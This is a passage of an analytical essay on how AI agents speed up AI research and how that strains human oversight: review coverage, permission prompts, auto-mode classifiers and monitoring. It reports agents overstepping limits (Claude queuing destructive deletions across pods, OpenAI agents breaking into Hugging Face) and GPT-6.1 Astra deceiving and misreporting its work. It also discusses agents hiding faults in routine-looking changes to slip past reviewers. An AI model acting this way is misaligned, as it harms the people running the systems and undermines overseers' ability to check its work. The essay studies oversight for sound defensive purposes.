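Even perfect time records wouldn't settle the elasticity. If researchers now spend 70% of their time on code, it could be 1.5, with an uplift of 2.86. It could also be one, with an uplift of 2.19, if they spend too much time coding because they enjoy it. Cunningham suggests adding a small inconvenience to each AI task, such as a five-minute delay, to see which tasks people drop. Ordinary logs could offer a rough version of this test whenever an agent slows down or goes offline. The test would show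 which tasks people themselves don't value much, but not whether they are right.

Cunningham also doubts that one elasticity can describe a large change, and compares cheap AI work to a machine that turns lead into gold. At today's prices, gold replaces little else, but if it became cheap enough, people would use it in place of steel and bronze. The elasticity for code may also change as its cost falls. After the first tenfold drop, people might use more code in place of some careful planning, but after the next they might only build more dashboards.

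For forecasts, it matters most whether the elasticity, σ, is above or below one. If coding took half the time before AI and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding gives an uplift of at most 2^(1/(1 − σ)) when σ is below one. That limit is 2 when σ is 0, 4 when it is 0.5 and 32 when it is 0.8, and there is no limit when σ is one or more.

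## What bottleneck estimates say about fully automated AI research

Session logs and Amdahl's law together seem to support a simple forecast about fully automated AI research:

1. Logs show that people still do part of the work.
2. That part limits how much AI can speed up research.
3. Research will therefore speed up only modestly until AI takes over the last of the human work, and then it will speed up enormously.

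Under Amdahl's law, research can go at most ten times faster if people still do a tenth of the original work. The limit rises as that share shrinks, and it disappears when people have none of the work left to do. But logs miss much of what people do, and the limit also depends on how far one kind of work can replace another.

### Tasks that never reach an agent

Logs show that agents at OpenAI needed help with more than half of the longer tasks they completed, which leaves little doubt that people still contribute. But logs cover only the tasks that someone chose to give an agent. Researchers presumably keep the tasks they expect agents to do badly, so logs tend to understate how much of the work people do.

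Researchers also change which tasks they give agents as the agents improve, which can make a trend in the logs the opposite of the real one. Suppose a researcher gives an agent 100 easy tasks in January and it completes 90. By July it can complete 95 of them, so the researcher also gives it 100 hard tasks, and it completes 50. The success rate in the log has fallen from 90% to 72.5%, even though the agent is better and does more of the work.

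OpenAI partly avoids this problem by comparing tasks that would take a person a similar amount of time. In several of these groups, success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. The comparison still leaves out any four-hour task that researchers kept for themselves and any session whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

Missing tasks also make it hard to tell why agents rarely do some kinds of work. OpenAI's agents may write little high-level planning because they are bad at it, or because researchers don't ask them to plan. Planning may also just take few words, since a decision to cancel a project fits in one sentence.

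### Epoch AI's task inventory

An analyst who wants to know what the logs leave out needs a list of research tasks from another source. Epoch AI's inventory of more than sixty tasks is the most detailed one so far. Epoch AI modeled it on O\*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but O\*NET's entries for computer researchers are too vague for tracking automation. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts seemed likely to be automated at very different times. The inventory's "run" phase, for example, separates watching training runs from keeping hardware healthy and keeping deployed models reliable.

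With such a list, a task that no one delegates still appears as an empty row. So far, OpenAI has sorted only its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, so an empty row could mean that people do all of that work or that nobody needs to do it. To distinguish the two, a company would have to record the hours people spend on every task, with or without an agent.

It would need those hours anyway, because the inventory doesn't weight its tasks by time. If agents fully automated 54 of 60 tasks, or 90%, the task count would suggest a maximum speedup of 10x. But if the other six tasks took 40% of researchers' time before AI, the maximum would be only 2.5x.

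Epoch AI calls its ratings of how far AI automates each task quite subjective, and notes that some tasks may become unnecessary. For example, people write memos to share their findings, but AI agents may share theirs in other ways, so a low rating for memo-writing might not mean that it would slow research down. The inventory is a good way to fill in missing rows, but someone still has to find out how long each task takes and whether research needs it.

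### Newman's case against AI 2027

Newman had asked for a list like this a year earlier. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) examines AI 2027, a forecast in which AI speeds up its own development until it far exceeds human ability. The forecast's estimate for each stage is the time human researchers would need with no growth in computing power, divided by the expected speedup from AI.

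| Stage | Years with human researchers | Speedup at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 | 5 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in every field | 95 | 250 |

Together the stages would take human researchers about 117 years. If each speedup stays at its starting value, they take about 1.8 years. (Adding medians like this is only a rough guide.)

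Newman objected that speedups this large require almost every detail of research to go faster. Suppose AI research involves 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the workload, and AI is no help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster.

Limiting the speedup to 100 would lengthen the three stages by only seven months, to about 2.4 years. With a limit of ten, they would take about 12 years. The forecast therefore depends much more on whether people still do a tenth of the work than on whether they still do a hundredth.

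The forecast had already addressed part of the objection. It described an AI that chooses experiments extremely well but doesn't speed up running them, which takes half of researchers' time. Progress could still more than double if the experiments were good enough. This is correct, because better choices make each experiment more useful. Newman replied that choosing experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late, and that better choices can't make up for every slow step.

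Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that AI 2027 defines a superhuman AI researcher as a system that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, only faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. This definition leaves no part of the job for people. Even if AI were only as good as people at Newman's ten activities, doing them 30 times faster would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000.

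Newman conceded that the argument from Amdahl's law rested mostly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The remaining disagreement was about how soon AI will have no serious weaknesses. Newman expected the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher to take longer than forecast, and thought superhuman coders might speed up research by less than five times.

Interaction logs are relevant to the period before full automation, when AI does some research tasks very well and others badly. They can't show how fast research would go once it is fully automated. Greenblatt thinks the main limit would then be computing power for experiments, and that much better judgement could perhaps make the same amount of computing power more than 100 times as useful. That guess extrapolates far beyond the differences between human researchers.

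Newman suggested watching whether AI speeds up a growing range of tasks or only a narrow set. In OpenAI's data, agents' output grew in every phase of research between January and August 2026, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. This growth mildly supports the forecast on this point, although more output does not necessarily mean faster work.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

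Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. In their model, output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ of every task:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)), with σ < 1

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below one, so every task is necessary. If the output of every task but one were infinite, total output would equal the output of that one task. Economists call such tasks weak links.

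In the model, fitted to American data, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060. In both cases, growth speeds up for decades because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but incomes become infinite only once machines can do every task.

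This supports the idea that the last human tasks are special, but not the idea that little happens until they go. The model's account of the past also argues against treating the human share as fixed. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, 87% of the growth in American business productivity between then and 2023 would not have happened. (Productivity here means output beyond what extra workers and machines explain.)

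The dates deserve little weight in a forecast about AI laboratories. An economy includes farms and hospitals, which may be much harder to automate than research on a computer. The model also comes from a preliminary draft. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

How much the remaining human work limits research depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose people keep a tenth of the original work and spend all their time on it, while everything else becomes instant. The maximum uplift is then 10 with an elasticity of zero, 100 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 10,000 with an elasticity of 0.75. Code seems to replace other research work fairly easily, but the tasks that people keep longest may be the hardest to replace. An elasticity estimated from coding could therefore overstate the maximum uplift.

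### Gains that compound while people set direction

Anthropic counters that gains can compound even if people keep setting the direction. Amdahl's law gives the speedup from today's AI when people do their current share of the work. It doesn't account for faster research producing a better model, which may leave people with less to do.

In a simple example, each new generation of models would take 24 months of research without AI. People must still do half of the original work at first, so the first generation takes 12 months. Each generation then cuts the human share by a fifth, so the second takes 9.6 months, the third 7.7, and so on. All future generations together would take 60 months, even though the human share never reaches zero.

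Either of two changes to the example would prevent this runaway. If people always have to do at least a tenth of the original work, no generation can take less than 2.4 months. If each generation needs 25% more research than the last because the easy ideas are gone, every generation takes 12 months and there is no acceleration. A single log estimate isn't enough to distinguish between these cases, but repeated estimates could at least show whether the human share is still falling.

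Each time the human share halves, the limit on speed doubles, whether the share falls from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. So there is no reason to expect one jump at the end. METR made a related criticism of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### From researcher uplift to AI progress

Forecasters often start from an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. To convert a time horizon into a speedup, an analyst has to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand on tasks of a given length.

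For example, a task might take eight hours without AI. With an agent, the researcher spends 20 minutes on the request, 30 waiting with nothing else to do, 70 checking the work and 40 repairing it. The total is 160 minutes, a speedup of 3. If a newer agent has twice the time horizon and halves the repair time, but its work takes just as long to check, the speedup rises only to about 3.4.

The next step is from faster researchers to faster AI progress, which also depends on computing power. In Redwood Research's rough model, Greenblatt estimates the pace of research on algorithms as:

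pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour is the factor by which AI speeds up researchers, and compute is the factor by which computing power for experiments changes. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. If compute stays the same, Kwa's estimate of a 2.83-fold researcher uplift gives a 2.83^0.55, or 1.77-fold, increase in that pace.

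Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. A 1.77-fold speedup in algorithmic progress therefore makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI assistance (2/3 × 1.77 + 1/3).

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with these the same uplift multiplies the speed of overall progress by about 1.2 and 1.7 respectively. The table uses 0.55 and Amdahl's law to show how a remaining human share would affect AI progress.

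| Original work that AI can't speed up | Maximum researcher uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

Removing human bottlenecks has a much smaller effect on AI progress than on researchers' output. Greenblatt suggests using the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, so it doesn't cover the case where no human work is left.

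### OpenAI's account of its own research

In September 2026, OpenAI published the most detailed figures on agent use inside an AI company. It combined usage records, counts of experiments and a classifier that judged whether agents had completed their tasks.

Before June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days, or about 25 hours, per day of human work. On average, each researcher therefore had roughly one agent running around the clock. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.

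Running time is a poor measure of work done, because an agent can spend eight hours on something useful or on repeated failures. The number of experiments per person is closer to research output. In August that number was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but available computing power had also grown, and OpenAI did not separate out its effect.

OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but that the overall pace of research probably won't rise as fast as these figures. It expects researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. It does not give a speedup for research as a whole, so its data show that agents do a lot more work, but not how much faster the company improves its models.

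A restriction at OpenAI gives some idea of how researchers respond to a bottleneck. On 7 August, the company restricted work on its Astra models after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the next week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that total use dropped by only about 2%.

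Researchers evidently found other uses for the chips when one line of work was blocked, which a calculation based on fixed proportions would not predict. But keeping chips busy is weak evidence of progress, because the replacement experiments may have been much less valuable than the original ones.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured how quickly the company's models improved. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October. The team reviewed computing power, staffing, employee surveys, and benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

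The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

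Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Running Greenblatt's formula backwards shows how much faster researchers would have to work. The table assumes that 80% of the extra pace comes from AI and that compute for experiments grows as before.

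| METR's analysis | Overall pace | Pace with AI's contribution only | Researcher uplift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate | 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.2 |
| All developers included | 1.4 | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 1.72 | 3.8 |
| Highest estimate | 2.9 | 2.52 | 8.7 |

Kwa's 2.83 falls comfortably within this range, but so would almost any serious estimate.

Cotra (2026) reaches a higher figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve roughly two to three times as fast. If labour and compute matter equally, researchers must be four to nine times faster to achieve this. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes a growing uplift.

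The adjustment for harder ideas is reasonable, and Greenblatt's formula leaves it out. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, but people often overestimate their own gains, so these reports are weak support for a figure as high as ten.

METR's assessment suggests that AI research can speed up before AI is able to do every human task. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw signs that it soon might. Even so, the pace of progress had probably doubled, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether human work was one of them or how closely METR could examine it.

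Benchmarks also favour tasks for which people have already decided what counts as success. A company could improve quickly on these tasks but more slowly at choosing research questions. METR acknowledges that the connection between benchmark scores and wider abilities is uncertain, and that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum score on more of the company's benchmarks.

Anthropic's own estimate appears to have been close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the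 company's early warning threshold.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is another measure of results. It shows how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record and proposed that companies use the measure to compare their progress. (Pachocki is the company's chief scientist.)

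Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse how 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 performed on the company's own code. They fit two straight lines to the logarithm of perplexity, another way to express loss. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

A factor of seven in loss is compatible with a factor of two in capabilities. The two figures describe different companies and are measured on different scales, and nobody has shown that achieving a given fall in loss in half the time also halves the time needed to reach a given research ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models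 learn to write code and solve science problems. Kaplan also published Anthropic's own loss curve, which likewise falls over time.

The faster fall could also have a cause other than AI. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and train on computing power it had not been using. On this account, the fall sped up mostly because delayed progress arrived all at once.

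That explanation fits the timing, but the change is large. Nine months at the new rate lower the measure by about 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. Two delayed years at the old rate account for only 0.044. But the old rate may be misleadingly low because it includes the years when pretraining had stalled, and larger training runs could explain much of the rest. Data from a few more models would help test this, since the faster rate should fade if it came from a one-off release of delayed progress.

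Capabilities have also accelerated before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of its four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The fourth measure, which gave models no outside tools and only five attempts, showed no change. Both episodes are reasons to look in logs for direct evidence of AI's contribution, since loss can't provide it.

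### Using a log estimate in a forecast

The labour term in Greenblatt's formula should be uplift in value. A time savings factor from logs can serve as an upper limit on that uplift if the analyst adds the hours people spend working without agents. Agent running time and the share of code that AI writes don't belong in the formula.

For Anthropic in the spring of 2026, a reasonable range for researcher uplift is about 1.6 to 4.3. The lower figure comes from Rush's discount for wordy and low-value code, and the higher one from assuming that coding used to take 70% of researchers' time. With labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7, AI progress would be between 1.1 and 2.2 times as fast as without AI assistance. The central estimate is about 1.5, but reporting it alone would hide most of the forecaster's uncertainty.

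This range describes the current pace. It doesn't give a date for full automation, which depends on how quickly the remaining human share is falling. Starting from 20% of the original work, that share would reach 1% in a little over four years if it halved every year, or in just over two years if it halved every six months.

Two measurements of the human share of research work are rarely enough to show how fast it is falling. Suppose an analyst estimates the share at 20% and, six months later, at 15%, each with an error of five points either way. The central estimates imply that the share halves about every 14 months, but the error ranges are consistent with anything from halving every four and a half months to not falling at all. Using the same people, task list and labelling rules each time would help, because errors that stay the same partly cancel out of the trend.

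Measuring every quarter, and again after each major new model, seems the minimum. In less than three months at OpenAI, agents went from running for fewer hours than people worked to running for three times as many hours as people worked. Each round should include tasks that people still do without an agent and a few fixed tasks repeated with every model. Forecasters should also compare the results with benchmark scores and loss. If researchers' uplift keeps rising while the models improve no faster, the bottleneck has probably moved to computing power or to a human step that the log doesn't cover.

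## Where human oversight gets squeezed

Calculations of research speed tend to make human review look like the best thing to cut. Suppose a code change used to take a person 270 minutes to write and 30 to review, so review was a tenth of the work. An agent then reduces the person's writing time to six minutes. Review now takes 30 of the remaining 36 minutes, or 83%. Eliminating the remaining writing time would make the work only 1.2 times as fast, while halving the review time would make it 1.7 times as fast.

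Skipping review also raises the time savings factor. Here the factor is 300 / 36, or about 8. If the person merges the change without reading it, the factor rises to 300 / 6, or 50. A fault that review would have caught lowers the factor only if someone finds it before the analyst calculates the factor.

In one essay, Anthropic describes its own review bottleneck as an example of Amdahl's law. It expects its engineers to stop writing code entirely once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and to review Claude's instead. If AI systems ever build their own successors, Anthropic expects most human effort to go into oversight and verification. It therefore expects people to keep doing review, one of the steps that now slows the company down.

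### Eight times the code, twice the review hours

Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week and spends 30 minutes reviewing each, or 50 hours in total. Agents then raise its output eightfold, the increase Anthropic reported for its code, and the team doubles its review time to 100 hours. If reviewers stay as careful as before, they can read 200 of the 800 changes:

share reviewed = growth in review hours / growth in output = 2 / 8 = 25%

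Reviewers are working twice as long, yet three quarters of the changes are accepted unread. Reading every change would take 400 hours. If output grew 45-fold, as Anthropic's later figure suggests, doubled review hours would cover less than 5% of it.

The team can review fewer changes, review each one faster, or hand review to AI. To compare these options using invented numbers, suppose that one change in 100 contains a serious fault. A careful half-hour review catches 70% of these faults, a quick review of seven and a half minutes catches 30%, and an AI reviewer catches a third. The riskiest-looking quarter of the changes contains 60% of all the faults and 60% of the faults the AI misses.

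| What the team does | Changes people read | Serious faults that get through per week |
|---|---|---|
| Before agents: careful review of everything | 100 of 100 | 0.3 |
| Careful review of a random quarter | 200 of 800 | 6.6 |
| Careful review of the riskiest quarter | 200 of 800 | 4.6 |
| Quick review of everything | 800 of 800 | 5.6 |
| AI review only | 0 of 800 | 5.3 |
| AI review, plus careful review of the riskiest quarter | 200 of 800 | 3.1 |

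When people review only some of the changes, they understand those well and the rest not at all. Reviewing a random sample gives a fair estimate of how many faults there are. Reviewing the riskiest changes catches more faults, but it depends on someone's guess about where the risk lies, and an agent trying to hide something from reviewers would put it in a change that looks routine.

When people review faster, they can still approve every item, so recorded coverage stays at 100%. In this example, a quick review of everything is better than a careful review of a random quarter as long as the quick review catches more than 17.5% of faults. But its catch rate could fall well below that without anyone noticing.

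An AI reviewer can read any amount of code. But people then learn about the code mostly from the reviewer's reports, and they need a way to check the reviewer too.

Even the best option in the table lets through ten times as many faults as the old figure of 0.3 a week, though the risk per change rises only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.39%. With eight times the output, that might be acceptable for ordinary bugs. It is much less acceptable if a single fault could do lasting damage, such as a flaw in the software that monitors the agents. AI review alone would have to catch 96% of faults to bring the weekly total back to 0.3.

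### How often people approve without looking

Claude Code's logs show how people behave when they have to approve an agent's work many times a day. Until August 2026, the tool asked for permission before each action by default, but users could switch the prompts off.

Anthropic studied these choices in February. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the share passed 40% after 750 sessions. These experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users.

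Both trends would make sense if experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a better use of their attention, but the interruption figures are weak evidence that it is happening. Users who have switched off permission prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission, so some of their extra interruptions probably replace refusals. Experienced users may also set longer tasks. If their turns contain twice as many actions as beginners' turns, they interrupt about as often per action.

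Growing trust may not explain all of the increase in automatic approval. Anthropic suggests that some people were just changing the settings to suit preferences they already had (study text in The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

In more recent figures from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses the prompts. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow practically anything.

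A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review. If only one command in 100 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve the other 99. Users push back more on bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude asks them to approve. Many of those rejections are probably changes of mind, like some of the pushback in SWE-chat, but they at least suggest that people read the plans.

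To find out whether people read the permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Once per session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

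The testers had no codebase of their own to protect, which may have made them less careful than usual, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Anthropic also ran the study itself and published it to explain why it was replacing the prompts. Still, the bias would have to be very large for the true catch rate to be good when the measured rate was 13.6%. The result applies to approving single commands. Reviewing a finished code change is a different task, with more to read but usually fewer interruptions.

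### What an AI reviewer adds

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier (an AI system that sorts actions into safe and risky), rather than the user, checks each action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown to the testers, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. The overlap between the two is revealing:

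| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), barely more than the classifier stopped alone. Testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so they were apparently worst at catching the ones it missed. Two checks with shared weaknesses stop less together than they would if their misses were independent, so the estimate for the best option in the invented example may be somewhat optimistic.

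This is good evidence that some human review catches very little and that AI review can increase total scrutiny. Anthropic also reports that, in a long session from its own research work, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas a tired person on their sixtieth prompt might well have approved them.

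Real sessions show the same pattern, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison leaves out unflagged sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't. If auto mode sessions also trigger more flags for minor problems, that alone would lower their share of serious cases.

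There is less evidence on AI code review. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on bugs that had got past all the checks in place at the time, presumably including human review. The reviewer would have caught about a third of them, which would be a real improvement.

But the result does not show that the AI reviewer could replace people, because the test left out every bug that people had already caught. Suppose a year's changes contain 100 serious bugs, and people catch 80 of them. The other 20 cause incidents, and an AI reviewer would have caught about seven of those, so people and the AI together would catch about 87. Without human review, the total would depend on how many of the first 80 the AI caught. If it caught 90% of them, the total would be about 79, nearly the same as people alone, but if it caught half, the total would be about 47. Anthropic has not published the share of human-caught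 bugs that the AI would catch, or how often it raises false alarms.

Automating one check can also increase the load on another. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Those teams may have been more active anyway, but someone still has to read the extra changes. At Nuro, one of the companies Anthropic describes, agents run overnight and leave finished pull requests for people to review in the morning. Reviewers now check the work after hours of it are done instead of along the way, so they have much more to read and are more tempted to accept it as is.

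A reviewer from the same model family as the agent may also share its blind spots. This matters more for mistakes about what the user wanted, or for an agent that hides what it did, than for typing errors. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice is compatible with the 13.6% result, since someone who sees one important request a day is likely to read it more closely than someone who sees a hundred trivial ones.

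### Delays that serve a purpose

Some human time slows research down without making it any safer. If a code change waits two days for someone to spend 20 minutes reading it, only the reading is a safeguard, so the company can shorten the wait without reducing the time spent reading. Permission prompts that people approve by reflex also mostly add delay rather than safety.

For ordinary faults, a rough test is whether a review saves more time than it takes:

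p × c > h

A review saves time on average if the chance that it catches a fault, multiplied by the hours the fault would waste, is greater than the hours the review takes. If one review in 50 catches a fault that would have wasted 30 hours, the average saving is 36 minutes, so a 20-minute review is worthwhile. The log records only the 20 minutes. Lost research hours are the wrong measure if the damage would fall on people outside the company or nobody could undo it. A review could then be worth keeping even if it never saves the researchers any time.

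OpenAI accepted several delays of this kind in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI writes that the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer than two weeks.

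Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra delay may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing down a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what people had asked without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports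 that OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at completing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour.

Both weaknesses would make human review harder. A busy reviewer often relies on the agent's own account of its work, and an inaccurate one can hide the change that needed attention. But an agent that persists without asking questions takes less of people's time, so GPT-6.1 Astra might well have scored better than its predecessor on a time savings factor. An analyst who looked only at speed would have seen no benefit in shelving it.

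OpenAI has also made some of these checks a standing requirement. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the company now evaluates a model's alignment before anyone may use it internally, and that a poor result can block its use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for every stage, from isolated environments during research to alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use.

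The pressure to shorten such checks will grow as research speeds up. If a model takes 24 weeks of research and two weeks of safety tests, the tests take up 8% of the schedule. If research becomes four times faster and the tests still take two weeks, they take up 25% and will look like the bottleneck. Any forecast that assumes full automation removes all human delays also assumes that companies will choose to remove this one, which they may not do and governments may not allow.

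Oversight also depends on what happens when people are slow. In a review queue, a slow reviewer holds up other people's work, so everyone has a reason to hurry or skip the check. In OpenAI's monitoring of training runs, by contrast, automated systems watch the agents and page the safety, security and research teams if an agent appears to have crossed a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so a slow response stops the work instead of letting it through.

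This arrangement sends only the rare serious cases to people and leaves the rest of the monitoring to machines. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. But the system depends on the automated monitors detecting the problem, and frequent false alarms could wear people down much as permission prompts do. OpenAI's post does not give a false-alarm rate.

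### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues, researchers at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, offer a way to tell whether oversight is keeping up. They distinguish the following quantities:

- Oversight demand is how much oversight the research needs.
- Oversight achieved is how much of it people and their tools actually carry out.
- Oversight capacity is how much they could carry out, given their expertise, time and tools.
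- The oversight gap is demand minus the amount achieved.

In the invented example, the team needs 400 hours of careful review a week and gets 100, so the gap is 300 hours. If the team could spare another 60 hours but spends them on new features, its review capacity is 160 hours. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't help much in that case, because the team already has review time it isn't using.

Hours are only a rough measure of oversight, since an hour from someone who knows the code well is worth more than an hour from someone who doesn't. Chan and colleagues worry that researchers who no longer do the work themselves will lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. There are hints of this at Anthropic, where one employee said it had been about five months since they last wrote any code, and another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".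 These are single remarks that Anthropic chose to publish, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave far more detailed records than people do, and companies can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. More capable agents may also make fewer mistakes. Chan and colleagues therefore don't assume the gap is growing. They propose 14 metrics for AI research automation, several of which are directly relevant to oversight.

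| Metric | What it tracks | What interaction logs can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | How much time people spend on each activity, including review of AI output | A rough estimate from gaps between messages; screen data would be better |
| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | The share of AI output with defects, at each level of review | Which changes an agent wrote; the defects come from bug and incident records |
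| AI subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Much of the raw evidence, but only for attempts that someone detects |
| AI permission lists | What agents may do with and without human approval | The permissions people really use, which may differ from official policy |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How far AI shapes choices such as launching a training run, and who checks it | The analysis an agent wrote, but not how much it influenced the decision |
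| Oversight red-teaming | How often oversight catches an AI that has instructions to cause trouble | Nothing from ordinary work; it takes an experiment |

Chan and colleagues consider time allocation, permission lists and the survey on high-stakes decisions the easiest for companies to start with. The retrospectives would take the most effort.

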